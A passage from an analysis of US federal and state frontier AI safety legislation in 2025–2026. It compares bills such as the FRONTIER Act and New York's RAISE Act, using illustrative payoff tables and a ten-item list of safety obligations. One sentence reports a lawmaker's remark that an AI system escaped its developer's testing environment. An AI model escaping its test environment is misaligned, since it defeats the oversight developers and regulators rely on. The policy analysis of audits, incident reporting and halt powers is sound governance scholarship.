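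For the annual defense authorization, negotiators from both chambers agree on one text, which each chamber then approves or rejects as a whole. This would have given a rider the protection that the moratorium lacked. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the bill, with President Trump's public support. But the bill needs Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and some Republican governors objected to losing their own powers. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that leaders would look for another place for the measure. Trump soon directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

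So a deadline did not help preemption, which had too many opponents to get into a bill or to stay in one. This fits Reynolds and Hanson's finding that leaders rarely accept an addition unless the committee leaders of both parties agree. After months of publicity, nobody could have added preemption unnoticed either. Cruz later called it "an important priority of the president" but was unsure of the votes, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

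Milder AI measures have become law through defense bills. The defense act for fiscal year 2021 included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research and required NIST, the government's standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The AI measure imposed no safety duties on developers. Trump vetoed the defense bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

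Provisions that cost companies money have had more trouble. The Senate's 2025 defense bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries, but negotiators dropped that clause. Export controls were again at issue in the defense bill in November 2026, according to the tracker in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

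### Preemption as half of a trade

Under the moratorium, supporters of state laws would have given them up and received nothing in return. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In principle, Congress could offer federal duties on developers in exchange for limits on state law. The table gives illustrative payoffs for two players, the president and the Senate Democrats whose votes are needed to end a filibuster.

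| Proposal | Senate Democrats | President | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption alone | −3 | +3 | Democrats filibuster |
| Federal safety duties alone | +4 | −1 | President vetoes |
| Both in one bill | +1 | +2 | Becomes law |
| Duties with half-strength preemption | +2.5 | +0.5 | Becomes law |

Blackburn's later position is consistent with such a trade. A summary from her office describes a broad bill that would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In return, large developers would have to write risk protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. She may not have given up much, though, since the state laws she defended in 2025 protected children and musicians and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

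State governments have no vote in this bargain. Like the legislator outside each trade in Riker and Brams's example, they can lose from a deal that others make. A federal law could improve on the status quo for every veto player in Washington while replacing state rules that some residents preferred. How much the states lose depends on whether they can still set stricter rules than the federal one.

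### The draft that tried the trade

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and two more members of each party joined them.

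The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented these duties as leading state rules turned into national standards.

Beyond the trade, the draft also covered the workforce, education, research and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporated several existing bipartisan bills. It would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing cyberthreat information until 2035.

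The bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office expected the bill to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Her office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

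Different groups objected to different parts:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed preemption. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Days before the release, the group had begun advertising in Massachusetts to put pressure on Trahan.
- Labor unions and consumer advocates also attacked the draft, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) linked to the three-year freeze on state laws.
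- A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours as inadequate to the "enormity" of the issue.
- The White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That skepticism applied to the safety duties.
- Some members of Congress had already held up the renewal of the cyberthreat law, partly because they disliked the federal cybersecurity agency. The draft brought that dispute into the AI debate.

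Industry groups opposed the draft too. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or in the full House.

Complaints from both sides don't prove that the trade was bad, because in a logroll like this one, safety groups would naturally object to preemption and the White House to new duties. The commission's response was more worrying for the sponsors, because Trahan was supposed to bring Democratic votes. If Democrats valued the federal duties at +2 instead of +4, the full bundle in the table would leave them 1 point worse off, and they would block it.

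The sponsors wrote that an AI policy would be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This is an argument for bipartisanship, and a narrow bill could be as bipartisan as a broad one.

### What the split kept and what it dropped

On July 23, the same six members introduced the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, without the workforce measures or the cyberthreat renewal. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the new bill "the frontier-oversight core" of the draft and notes that seven weeks was fast for Congress.

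No sponsor has said outright why they split the draft, but their statements contain hints. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), two of them call the bill "targeted". A third, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a bill that "can actually pass this Congress" and called it only a first step. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *What They're Saying* describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", with narrower preemption and sharper audit and reporting rules. That wording suggests committee boundaries influenced the split, because Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

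The duties in the July bill increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks no later than deployment, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
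- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain an independent verification organization. This is an outside assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, that can see the developer's unredacted records at any time.

The assessor judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

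The July bill would cover five of the ten items on the completeness list: a published framework, independent audits, incident reporting, a regulator with rulemaking power, and power to halt a model. Weight security might become a sixth. The bill sets no standard for it, but frameworks would have to cover it, and the regulator would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Developers would have to publish risk assessments, but the bill doesn't say which tests they must run. It also has no shutdown requirement. Developers would face fines, and willful violations of an emergency order would be crimes, but the summary lists no duty to pay damages to people harmed by a model.

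Unbundling seems to have removed one obligation. The draft protected whistleblowers, but the July summary lists no such protection. The sponsors may have left it out so that the bill would avoid labor law and the committee responsible for it, though none of them has said so.

The July bill's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's and covers only three functions: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reporting. California's whistleblower rules would apparently remain in force. California would then have six of the ten obligations, five federal and one state, compared with the three in SB 53. But it could no longer set stricter rules on the three preempted functions. The summary gives no end date for preemption, so it might last longer than the draft's version, which would have expired after three years.

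### Did the smaller bill do better?

The smaller bill won over some of the draft's critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had criticized the draft but supported the FRONTIER Act, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called the act "meaningfully better" than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best AI safety bill yet introduced anywhere, but that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

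Trahan's office collected most of these comments, so they are a selective sample. They also don't show that breadth had been the problem. The critics who explained their change of mind mostly mentioned narrower preemption and stronger audits, and nobody in the collection said that dropping the workforce or cyberthreat provisions had won them over. Events may also have helped, since Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned when introducing the bill that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

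The remaining objection to the preemption clause came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies audits of AI companies. It wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If preemption took effect at once, the state laws would stop applying before the regulator had finished its first 180 days of rulemaking.

The bill also had to compete for Congress's time. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced and lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. Even committee approval might not have helped much, because none of the 11 AI bills that Saxena counted as clearing House committees that summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

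Those 11 bills show that AI bills smaller than a 269-page package can also stall, but they are weak evidence about which kind of bill moves faster. Some of them had been waiting for only a few working weeks because the House takes a long break in August, and no comparable group of broad AI bills had cleared committee.

In the same week, the House did pass a bill on data centers and electricity costs. It would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. House leaders could thus find time for a narrow AI-related bill, but this one addressed voters' electricity costs and only required regulators to consider a standard, two advantages that a narrow bill on model audits lacks.

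Members of Congress kept introducing small frontier AI bills anyway. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Another bill would help AI companies and security researchers share information about threats such as foreign rivals copying American models. It has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor in each chamber (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

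### Three frontier bills after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In early December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

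| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding requirement before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
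| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Secretary of Commerce can block release or order an emergency halt |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Unlike the other two bills, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

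All three bills combine several obligations in one text and put a new regulator in the Commerce Department in charge of them. Members of Congress have separated the June draft's subjects but kept its safety obligations together. This approach looks more like California's SB 1047, which covered one subject and imposed many duties, than like a series of small laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act no longer displaces stronger state laws, so its federal rules would set a minimum standard. Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking. An obvious explanation is that he supported the bill in exchange for preemption and left when Trahan dropped it. He has not confirmed this, and the election is another possible reason, since Republicans will soon be in the minority and have less control over what a bill contains.

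The election also changed Trahan's incentives. In July she needed a Republican partner to get a hearing in a Republican House. From January, House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes, and many of her allies had liked preemption least of everything in her proposal.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three bills and leaves stronger state laws in place, yet it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. This is some evidence against the idea that Republicans will only accept mild bills or demand preemption in return. One House member is too few to suggest a pattern, but the Act shows that a strict bill with many obligations can attract at least some support from both parties.

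Schiff's bills fit the usual expectation better. His narrow bill on sharing threat information had Republican partners from the start, while the MONITOR Act has none so far. But the narrow bill mostly lets companies cooperate, while the MONITOR Act would require them to get permission. Strictness could therefore explain the difference in Republican support as easily as breadth could.

### How breadth multiplies committee claims

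Each subject added to a bill can give another committee a claim to it, and Krutz found that these conflicts over jurisdiction were one reason leaders turned to omnibus packages. The June draft would probably have involved at least four House committees: Energy and Commerce for the frontier rules, Science for research and NIST, Education and Workforce for the job measures, and Homeland Security for cyberthreats. Obernolte and Trahan could not settle competing claims by themselves because, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes, neither has a leadership role on Energy and Commerce.

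The smaller FRONTIER Act still went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A second referral doesn't always create a second veto, since the Speaker can limit the time an additional committee has. But a chair who objects can at least delay the bill if the Speaker doesn't want a fight.

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee covers both interstate commerce and science and technology policy, and it oversees NIST, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). It could therefore handle most of a bill that the House would split between two committees.

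The choice of agency also affects which committees work on a bill. Blackburn's proposal would send developers' reports to the Department of Homeland Security, which gives the Homeland Security committees a reason to get involved. The three December proposals all put their regulator in the Commerce Department, perhaps partly because CAISI is already there. That choice also keeps much of the work with committees that have handled AI before.

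Senators have tried to get around these boundaries before. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three colleagues organized closed AI forums for senators, and they then prepared a report on AI policy. Axios (2024) reported that other senators were unhappy that they couldn't ask questions at the forums. One source complained of "a little bit of bogarting of territory" from the regular committees.

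Several Democrats now want a new committee for AI. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the Office of Sen. Gallego, asks for one from the start of the next Congress. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader suggesting a select committee to "complement" the existing ones. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the post, prefers a joint committee of both chambers.

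Whether this would help a broad bill depends on the new committee's powers. If it could send AI bills directly to the floor, it might replace several chairs with one, and the bill's sponsor would have fewer people to satisfy. A committee that only held hearings would leave the other chairs' powers intact. One with partial authority over bills might be worse than either, because a sponsor could need its approval as well as theirs.

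### Who can block a bill from January 2027

Democrats will control the House, so Republican objections there will no longer be enough to stop a bill that Democrats agree on. Democrats will also replace Republican committee chairs, including Cruz at Senate Commerce. The critics on the House Democratic commission on AI will matter more, because Democratic leaders are unlikely to want a floor fight with their own members over preemption.

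Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would still need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. To override a veto with all senators voting, they would need 11 Republican votes, plus a two-thirds majority in the House. Each seat below 56 would add one to the number of Republican senators needed in both cases.

The fourth-most-sympathetic Republican senator would probably accept a wider range of AI bills than President Trump would. If so, under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a bill that Trump will sign will usually have the 60 votes as well. Weakening the filibuster would then achieve little, because Democrats would still face his veto.

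His position on AI rules has also changed. In June he ordered a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Hashim and colleagues reported that by December a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They add that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would, in effect, put the administration's current practice into law.

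A president who already demands audits has less to lose from a law that requires them. If the safety duties in the earlier table were worth +0.5 to Trump instead of −1, he would sign them without any preemption. But a statute can also limit a president. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Trump might prefer to decide case by case whether to act.

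In public, at least, Democrats disagree more about how to organize the work than about what to regulate. Hickenlooper wants outside evaluation of AI systems, measures against cyberattacks and biological risks, and possibly a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers. He proposes to start with "enforceable guardrails today" and build a long-term framework later. This is an incremental route, but its first step would include some of the strictest obligations on the completeness list.

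Some Democrats may also see an advantage in a veto. Hickenlooper described the two years before the presidential election as an "audition" for his party, with AI safety as one of its three priorities. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Blame-game models predict that legislators will deliberately provoke vetoes under these conditions, but such strong public support also gives Trump a reason to sign an AI safety bill.

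From January, Democratic leaders can also decide which AI measures to attach to spending and defense bills, as Republican leaders tried to do in 2025. A modest audit or incident-reporting rule would have a better chance of passing this way than preemption did, especially if the administration already favors audits. But the bill carrying it will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can threaten to veto it. He could also ask for preemption in exchange for signing, and Trahan and her colleagues would then face much the same bargain that she and Obernolte tried to strike in June.

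## Do later small laws fill the gaps left by the first?

SB 53 left seven of the ten safety obligations on the completeness list out of binding law. By December 2026, other states had filled two of those gaps: New York created a regulator that can issue rules, and Illinois required independent audits. Together, the three states have enacted five of the ten obligations, but no single state has enacted more than four. California also passed a second law, SB 813, which lets the state approve AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

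### New York cut its bill back to match California's

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, Senate bill S6953-A, would have required yearly outside audits and protected workers who reported dangers. The legislature dropped both provisions before passing the bill in June 2025. The bill was still demanding, and *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval* (Miller, 2025) described it as modeled on the California proposal that Newsom had vetoed.

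Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on RAISE, and in the meantime Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul signed RAISE on December 19 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews also points to pressure from the technology industry.

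The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the act's whole text. The table compares the version in *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) with the final one (New York State Senate, 2026).

| Matter | As passed, June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against catastrophe | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer describes its own and must follow the description |
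| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No rule |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
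| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | No provision |
| Rulemaking | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The June version would have scored about five on the completeness list: a safety framework, testing, incident reporting, weight security and a court's power to forbid a release. The final version scores three. By "broad", Hochul seems to have meant that the obligations were too open-ended, rather than too numerous. Her rewrite removed open-ended duties, such as preventing "unreasonable risk", and added several administrative ones.

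The main gain is the new office, which can issue rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Its rules probably can't require audits or extend the main duties to smaller companies, since the statute itself sets the revenue and computing thresholds.

New York also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but this doesn't count as a power to block a model. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office can't reject one because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

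### Illinois brought back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law follows the template of the earlier laws in California and New York. It matches New York's incident-reporting deadlines, maximum penalties and disclosure statement. Like California's law but unlike New York's, it protects whistleblowers.

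The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. Every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year from January 1, 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

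The Illinois wording is close to the audit clause in New York's S6953-A. Both drafts require the developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit compliance, with an assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. California's SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. The obligation failed in California in 2024 and in New York in 2025, then became law in Illinois in 2026.

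The Illinois audit has limits, however. It covers the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, but not those on incident reports and whistleblowers. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Developers can redact even the state's copy to protect trade secrets, whereas S6953-A would have allowed redactions in that copy only where federal law required them. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, so the first audits will examine frameworks that are new, at least under Illinois law.

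Illinois legislators had broader bills to choose from than SB 315. Representative Daniel Didech, SB 315's House sponsor, had also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined frontier safety with rules for chatbots. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), included a public computing cluster called ILCompute, much like California's CalCompute. SB 315 contains neither the chatbot rules nor the cluster. It passed the House 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

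### California's second law approves auditors but orders no audits

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presented it as proof that California was leading on AI risk because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must set criteria for auditors' expertise and independence, as well as procedures for suspending an auditor that falls short. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

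SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit. An approved auditor must send the state a yearly report on its own methods but need not report on the models it has examined. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That may give some companies a reason to volunteer for an audit.

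An earlier version would have created a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

### What the series has recovered

In the table, "partial" means that a law covers the subject but leaves the substance to developers, or sets up part of what a duty would need without imposing the duty itself. The table counts enacted duties that have not yet taken effect. As of December 2026, these include everything in RAISE and SB 315, which both take effect on January 1, 2027.

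| Obligation | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent |
| Pre-deployment testing | Binding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Independent audit | Binding | Absent | Absent | Binding | Partial |
| Incident reporting | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent |
| Whistleblower protection | Binding | Binding | Absent | Binding | Absent |
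| Security of model weights | Binding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Shutdown capability | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Liability for harm | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Regulator with rulemaking power | Binding | Absent | Binding | Partial | Absent |
| Power to block or halt a model | Binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Binding obligations** | **10** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **0** |

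Illinois gets partial credit for a regulator because its emergency management agency can decide what a disclosure statement must contain, but the law gives the agency no general power to make rules. New York gets no credit for whistleblower protection, although general employment law may protect some whistleblowers.

California still has three binding obligations, New York has three and Illinois has four. Five obligations are binding in at least one of the three states, and another two, testing and weight security, are partial wherever frontier developers have duties. No state has enacted a shutdown requirement, new liability for harm or a power to halt a model, the three measures that would do most to stop a dangerous model or make its developer pay for the damage.

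For a large developer that operates in all three states, the states' combined requirements are the better measure of its legal burden. It must publish a framework, hire an auditor for Illinois and answer to New York's rulemaking office. A developer that must report a serious incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

Adding the state laws together overstates what each government can do. California's attorney general can't enforce the Illinois audit duty, and New York's office can't write rules for California. A state can also lose the benefit of another state's law if the other state repeals it or a company stops operating there. Some benefits do cross state borders, since anyone can read an audit report that a developer publishes for Illinois.

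### How one law can lead to another

Shared text is the easiest mechanism to see in the record. A legislator who copies a definition of "critical safety incident" doesn't have to write one, and companies don't have to comply with two versions. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both also use SB 53's computing threshold and revenue test.

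Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe "an emerging patchwork" of state laws, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model. The core definitions match, but a developer still has to deal with different agencies, deadlines and start dates.

Copying also spread clauses that had failed elsewhere, as the Illinois audit shows. A failed bill can therefore make a later one easier to draft, which is a reason to write ambitious first drafts, even for people who expect to pass only small laws.

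A second mechanism is that complying with one law can reduce the cost of complying with the next. In the lobbying model used earlier, a group fights any bill that would cost it more than 5. Suppose a framework and incident reports would cost a developer 6, and audits another 3. In the first state, the developer would fight a bill that contained all of them, because the total is 9. Once it has paid for the framework and the reporting system elsewhere, the same bill in a second state would cost it only about 3, so it would let the bill pass. It would still fight a liability clause that cost 8, because complying with SB 53 does not reduce that cost.

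The model also predicts that companies will resist whatever goes beyond the first law. This fits New York, where large developers already faced SB 53 when Hochul made her decision and industry pressure continued. The final text kept most of the provisions that matched California's rules but dropped most of those that went further.

The Illinois House's unanimous vote for mandatory audits is harder to interpret. It may mean that companies had stopped resisting, but legislators sometimes vote for bills that companies oppose, as California's did with SB 1047. A better test is whether developers that objected to audits in 2024, as Anthropic did to some of the rules in SB 1047, accepted the Illinois version. Even if they did, the reason might be that an audit against a company's own framework is milder than one against a legal standard of reasonable care.

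Officials might also learn from the reports they receive and close the gaps they reveal. This can't explain much of what happened in 2026. California's rules had been in force for only about six months when Pritzker signed SB 315, and New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. The first annual report from New York's office is due in January 2028, and the Illinois agency's first is due a year later. The laws do provide for this kind of learning, since both reports must include any changes to the law that officials recommend.

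The definition of an incident may leave officials with little to study. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the final RAISE Act doesn't require a report. Officials may then conclude that thefts are rare and that a security standard is unnecessary. The June 2025 version would have required a report of any theft that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. New York can try to close this gap through rulemaking, because its office is allowed to ask for additional safety information, but Illinois would probably need a new statute.

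A common cause could also have produced all these laws without any of them leading to the next. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed SB 813, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Governors frustrated with Congress and alarmed by stronger models might have signed bills in 2026 even if SB 53 had failed. Those bills would probably have been less alike, though, since the matching definitions are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

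### How a weak first law can block a second

The case against starting small follows from the same veto bargaining that favors narrow bills, whether or not voters lose interest. In Cameron and McCarty's example, the legislature wants a policy of 1 and the executive wants 0.25. The executive will sign any bill up to 0.5 as long as current policy is 0.

Now suppose the legislature begins with a modest law at 0.2. The executive is almost satisfied and will sign nothing beyond 0.3. If the first law is exactly at 0.25, the executive will veto every further step. The legislature could have got 0.5 by asking for it at the start. Passing a modest law first removed the executive's main reason to accept a stricter bill, which was that having no law was worse.

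A drop in public pressure after the first law passes can strengthen this effect. A governor who has signed a "landmark" AI safety law can answer critics by pointing to it, and a legislator who wants credit for acting on AI may move on to chatbots or data centers. The second safety bill then competes for floor time with less public demand behind it.

The few state laws enacted so far fit this argument well. New York and Illinois added obligations to the overall list, but these were their first frontier safety laws, so each governor was comparing the bill with no state law on the subject. Only California has passed a second law, SB 813, and it added nothing binding on developers. Laws that spread from state to state may therefore avoid the problem that stops a single state from going further. If so, Illinois may stay at four obligations for some time, and new obligations are more likely to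 come from states that have not yet acted.

However, a single follow-up law is very little evidence. SB 813 passed less than a year after SB 53, and McNerney's bill addressed audit quality, which a state might reasonably take up before making audits mandatory. The bargaining example also assumes that the executive's preferences stay fixed. If new evidence moves the executive's ideal from 0.25 to 0.6, a law already at 0.25 can rise to 0.95, close to the legislature's ideal. A weak first law therefore does the most harm where opinion is stable.

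Copying a law's text can also spread its weak definitions. The June 2025 version of RAISE covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's knowledge or outputs. It also put its main duties on any developer that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training, so a well-funded startup with few customers would have been covered. The final version and SB 315 have no separate rule for distilled models and use the revenue test instead of the spending test. The final version did strengthen one part of the law by lowering the threshold for mass harm from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

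Illinois legislators were willing to go further than California on audits, but they adopted the same narrow definition of which thefts of model weights must be reported. They probably did so to keep the laws uniform, since a second law is easier to pass when it resembles the first. Once companies have built their reporting systems around one definition, a state that adopts a better one adds to their compliance costs and invites complaints about a patchwork of state laws, which makes the definition hard to improve.

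New York's experience can support either side of this argument. SB 53 gave Hochul a mild, respectable alternative to the bill before her, and she took it. Without SB 53, she might have made smaller amendments and signed a stricter law. She might also have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed a similar one in California, leaving New York with no frontier law. Given her objections and the industry's pressure, a stricter law seems less likely than a veto, though still possible.

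A series of mild state laws can also become the model for a federal law that stops states from going further. If three large states require little more than disclosure, a federal bill that requires disclosure and displaces state law looks like a reasonable way to unify the rules. If it passed, states could no longer add audits or liability. The federal bills of 2026 have not followed this pattern so far. The June draft included outside audits, and the December proposals go well beyond any state law and leave stronger state laws in force. Future sponsors could still choose the milder model.

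Illinois has some protection against a weak federal substitute. Its agency can let developers comply with a federal standard instead of the state law, but only if that standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those the state law requires. This condition doesn't bind Congress, which can displace the state law whatever it contains. Another bill from the Illinois General Assembly was more generous to developers and would have accepted a commitment to the EU's safety requirements, or certain agreements with a federal agency, as compliance with part of its own rules.

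### Why half the list may be worth less than half

Many obligations are complements, so each adds more safety when the other is in force. Counting obligations misses this because it treats each one as adding the same amount of safety, whatever else is in force. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. The value of that verification depends on what the auditor verifies.

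A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates the size of the effect. In this model, the protection a law provides equals the strength of its safety standard multiplied by the chance that somebody detects a breach, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | No audit (0.2 chance of detection) | Audit (0.9 chance of detection) | Gain from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak standard (0.2) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
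| Strong standard (0.9) | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The same audit adds four and a half times as much protection when the standard is strong as when it is weak. A jurisdiction with the audit but not the strong standard gets only 22 percent of the protection that the two together would provide, and one with the strong standard but no audit gets no more than that.

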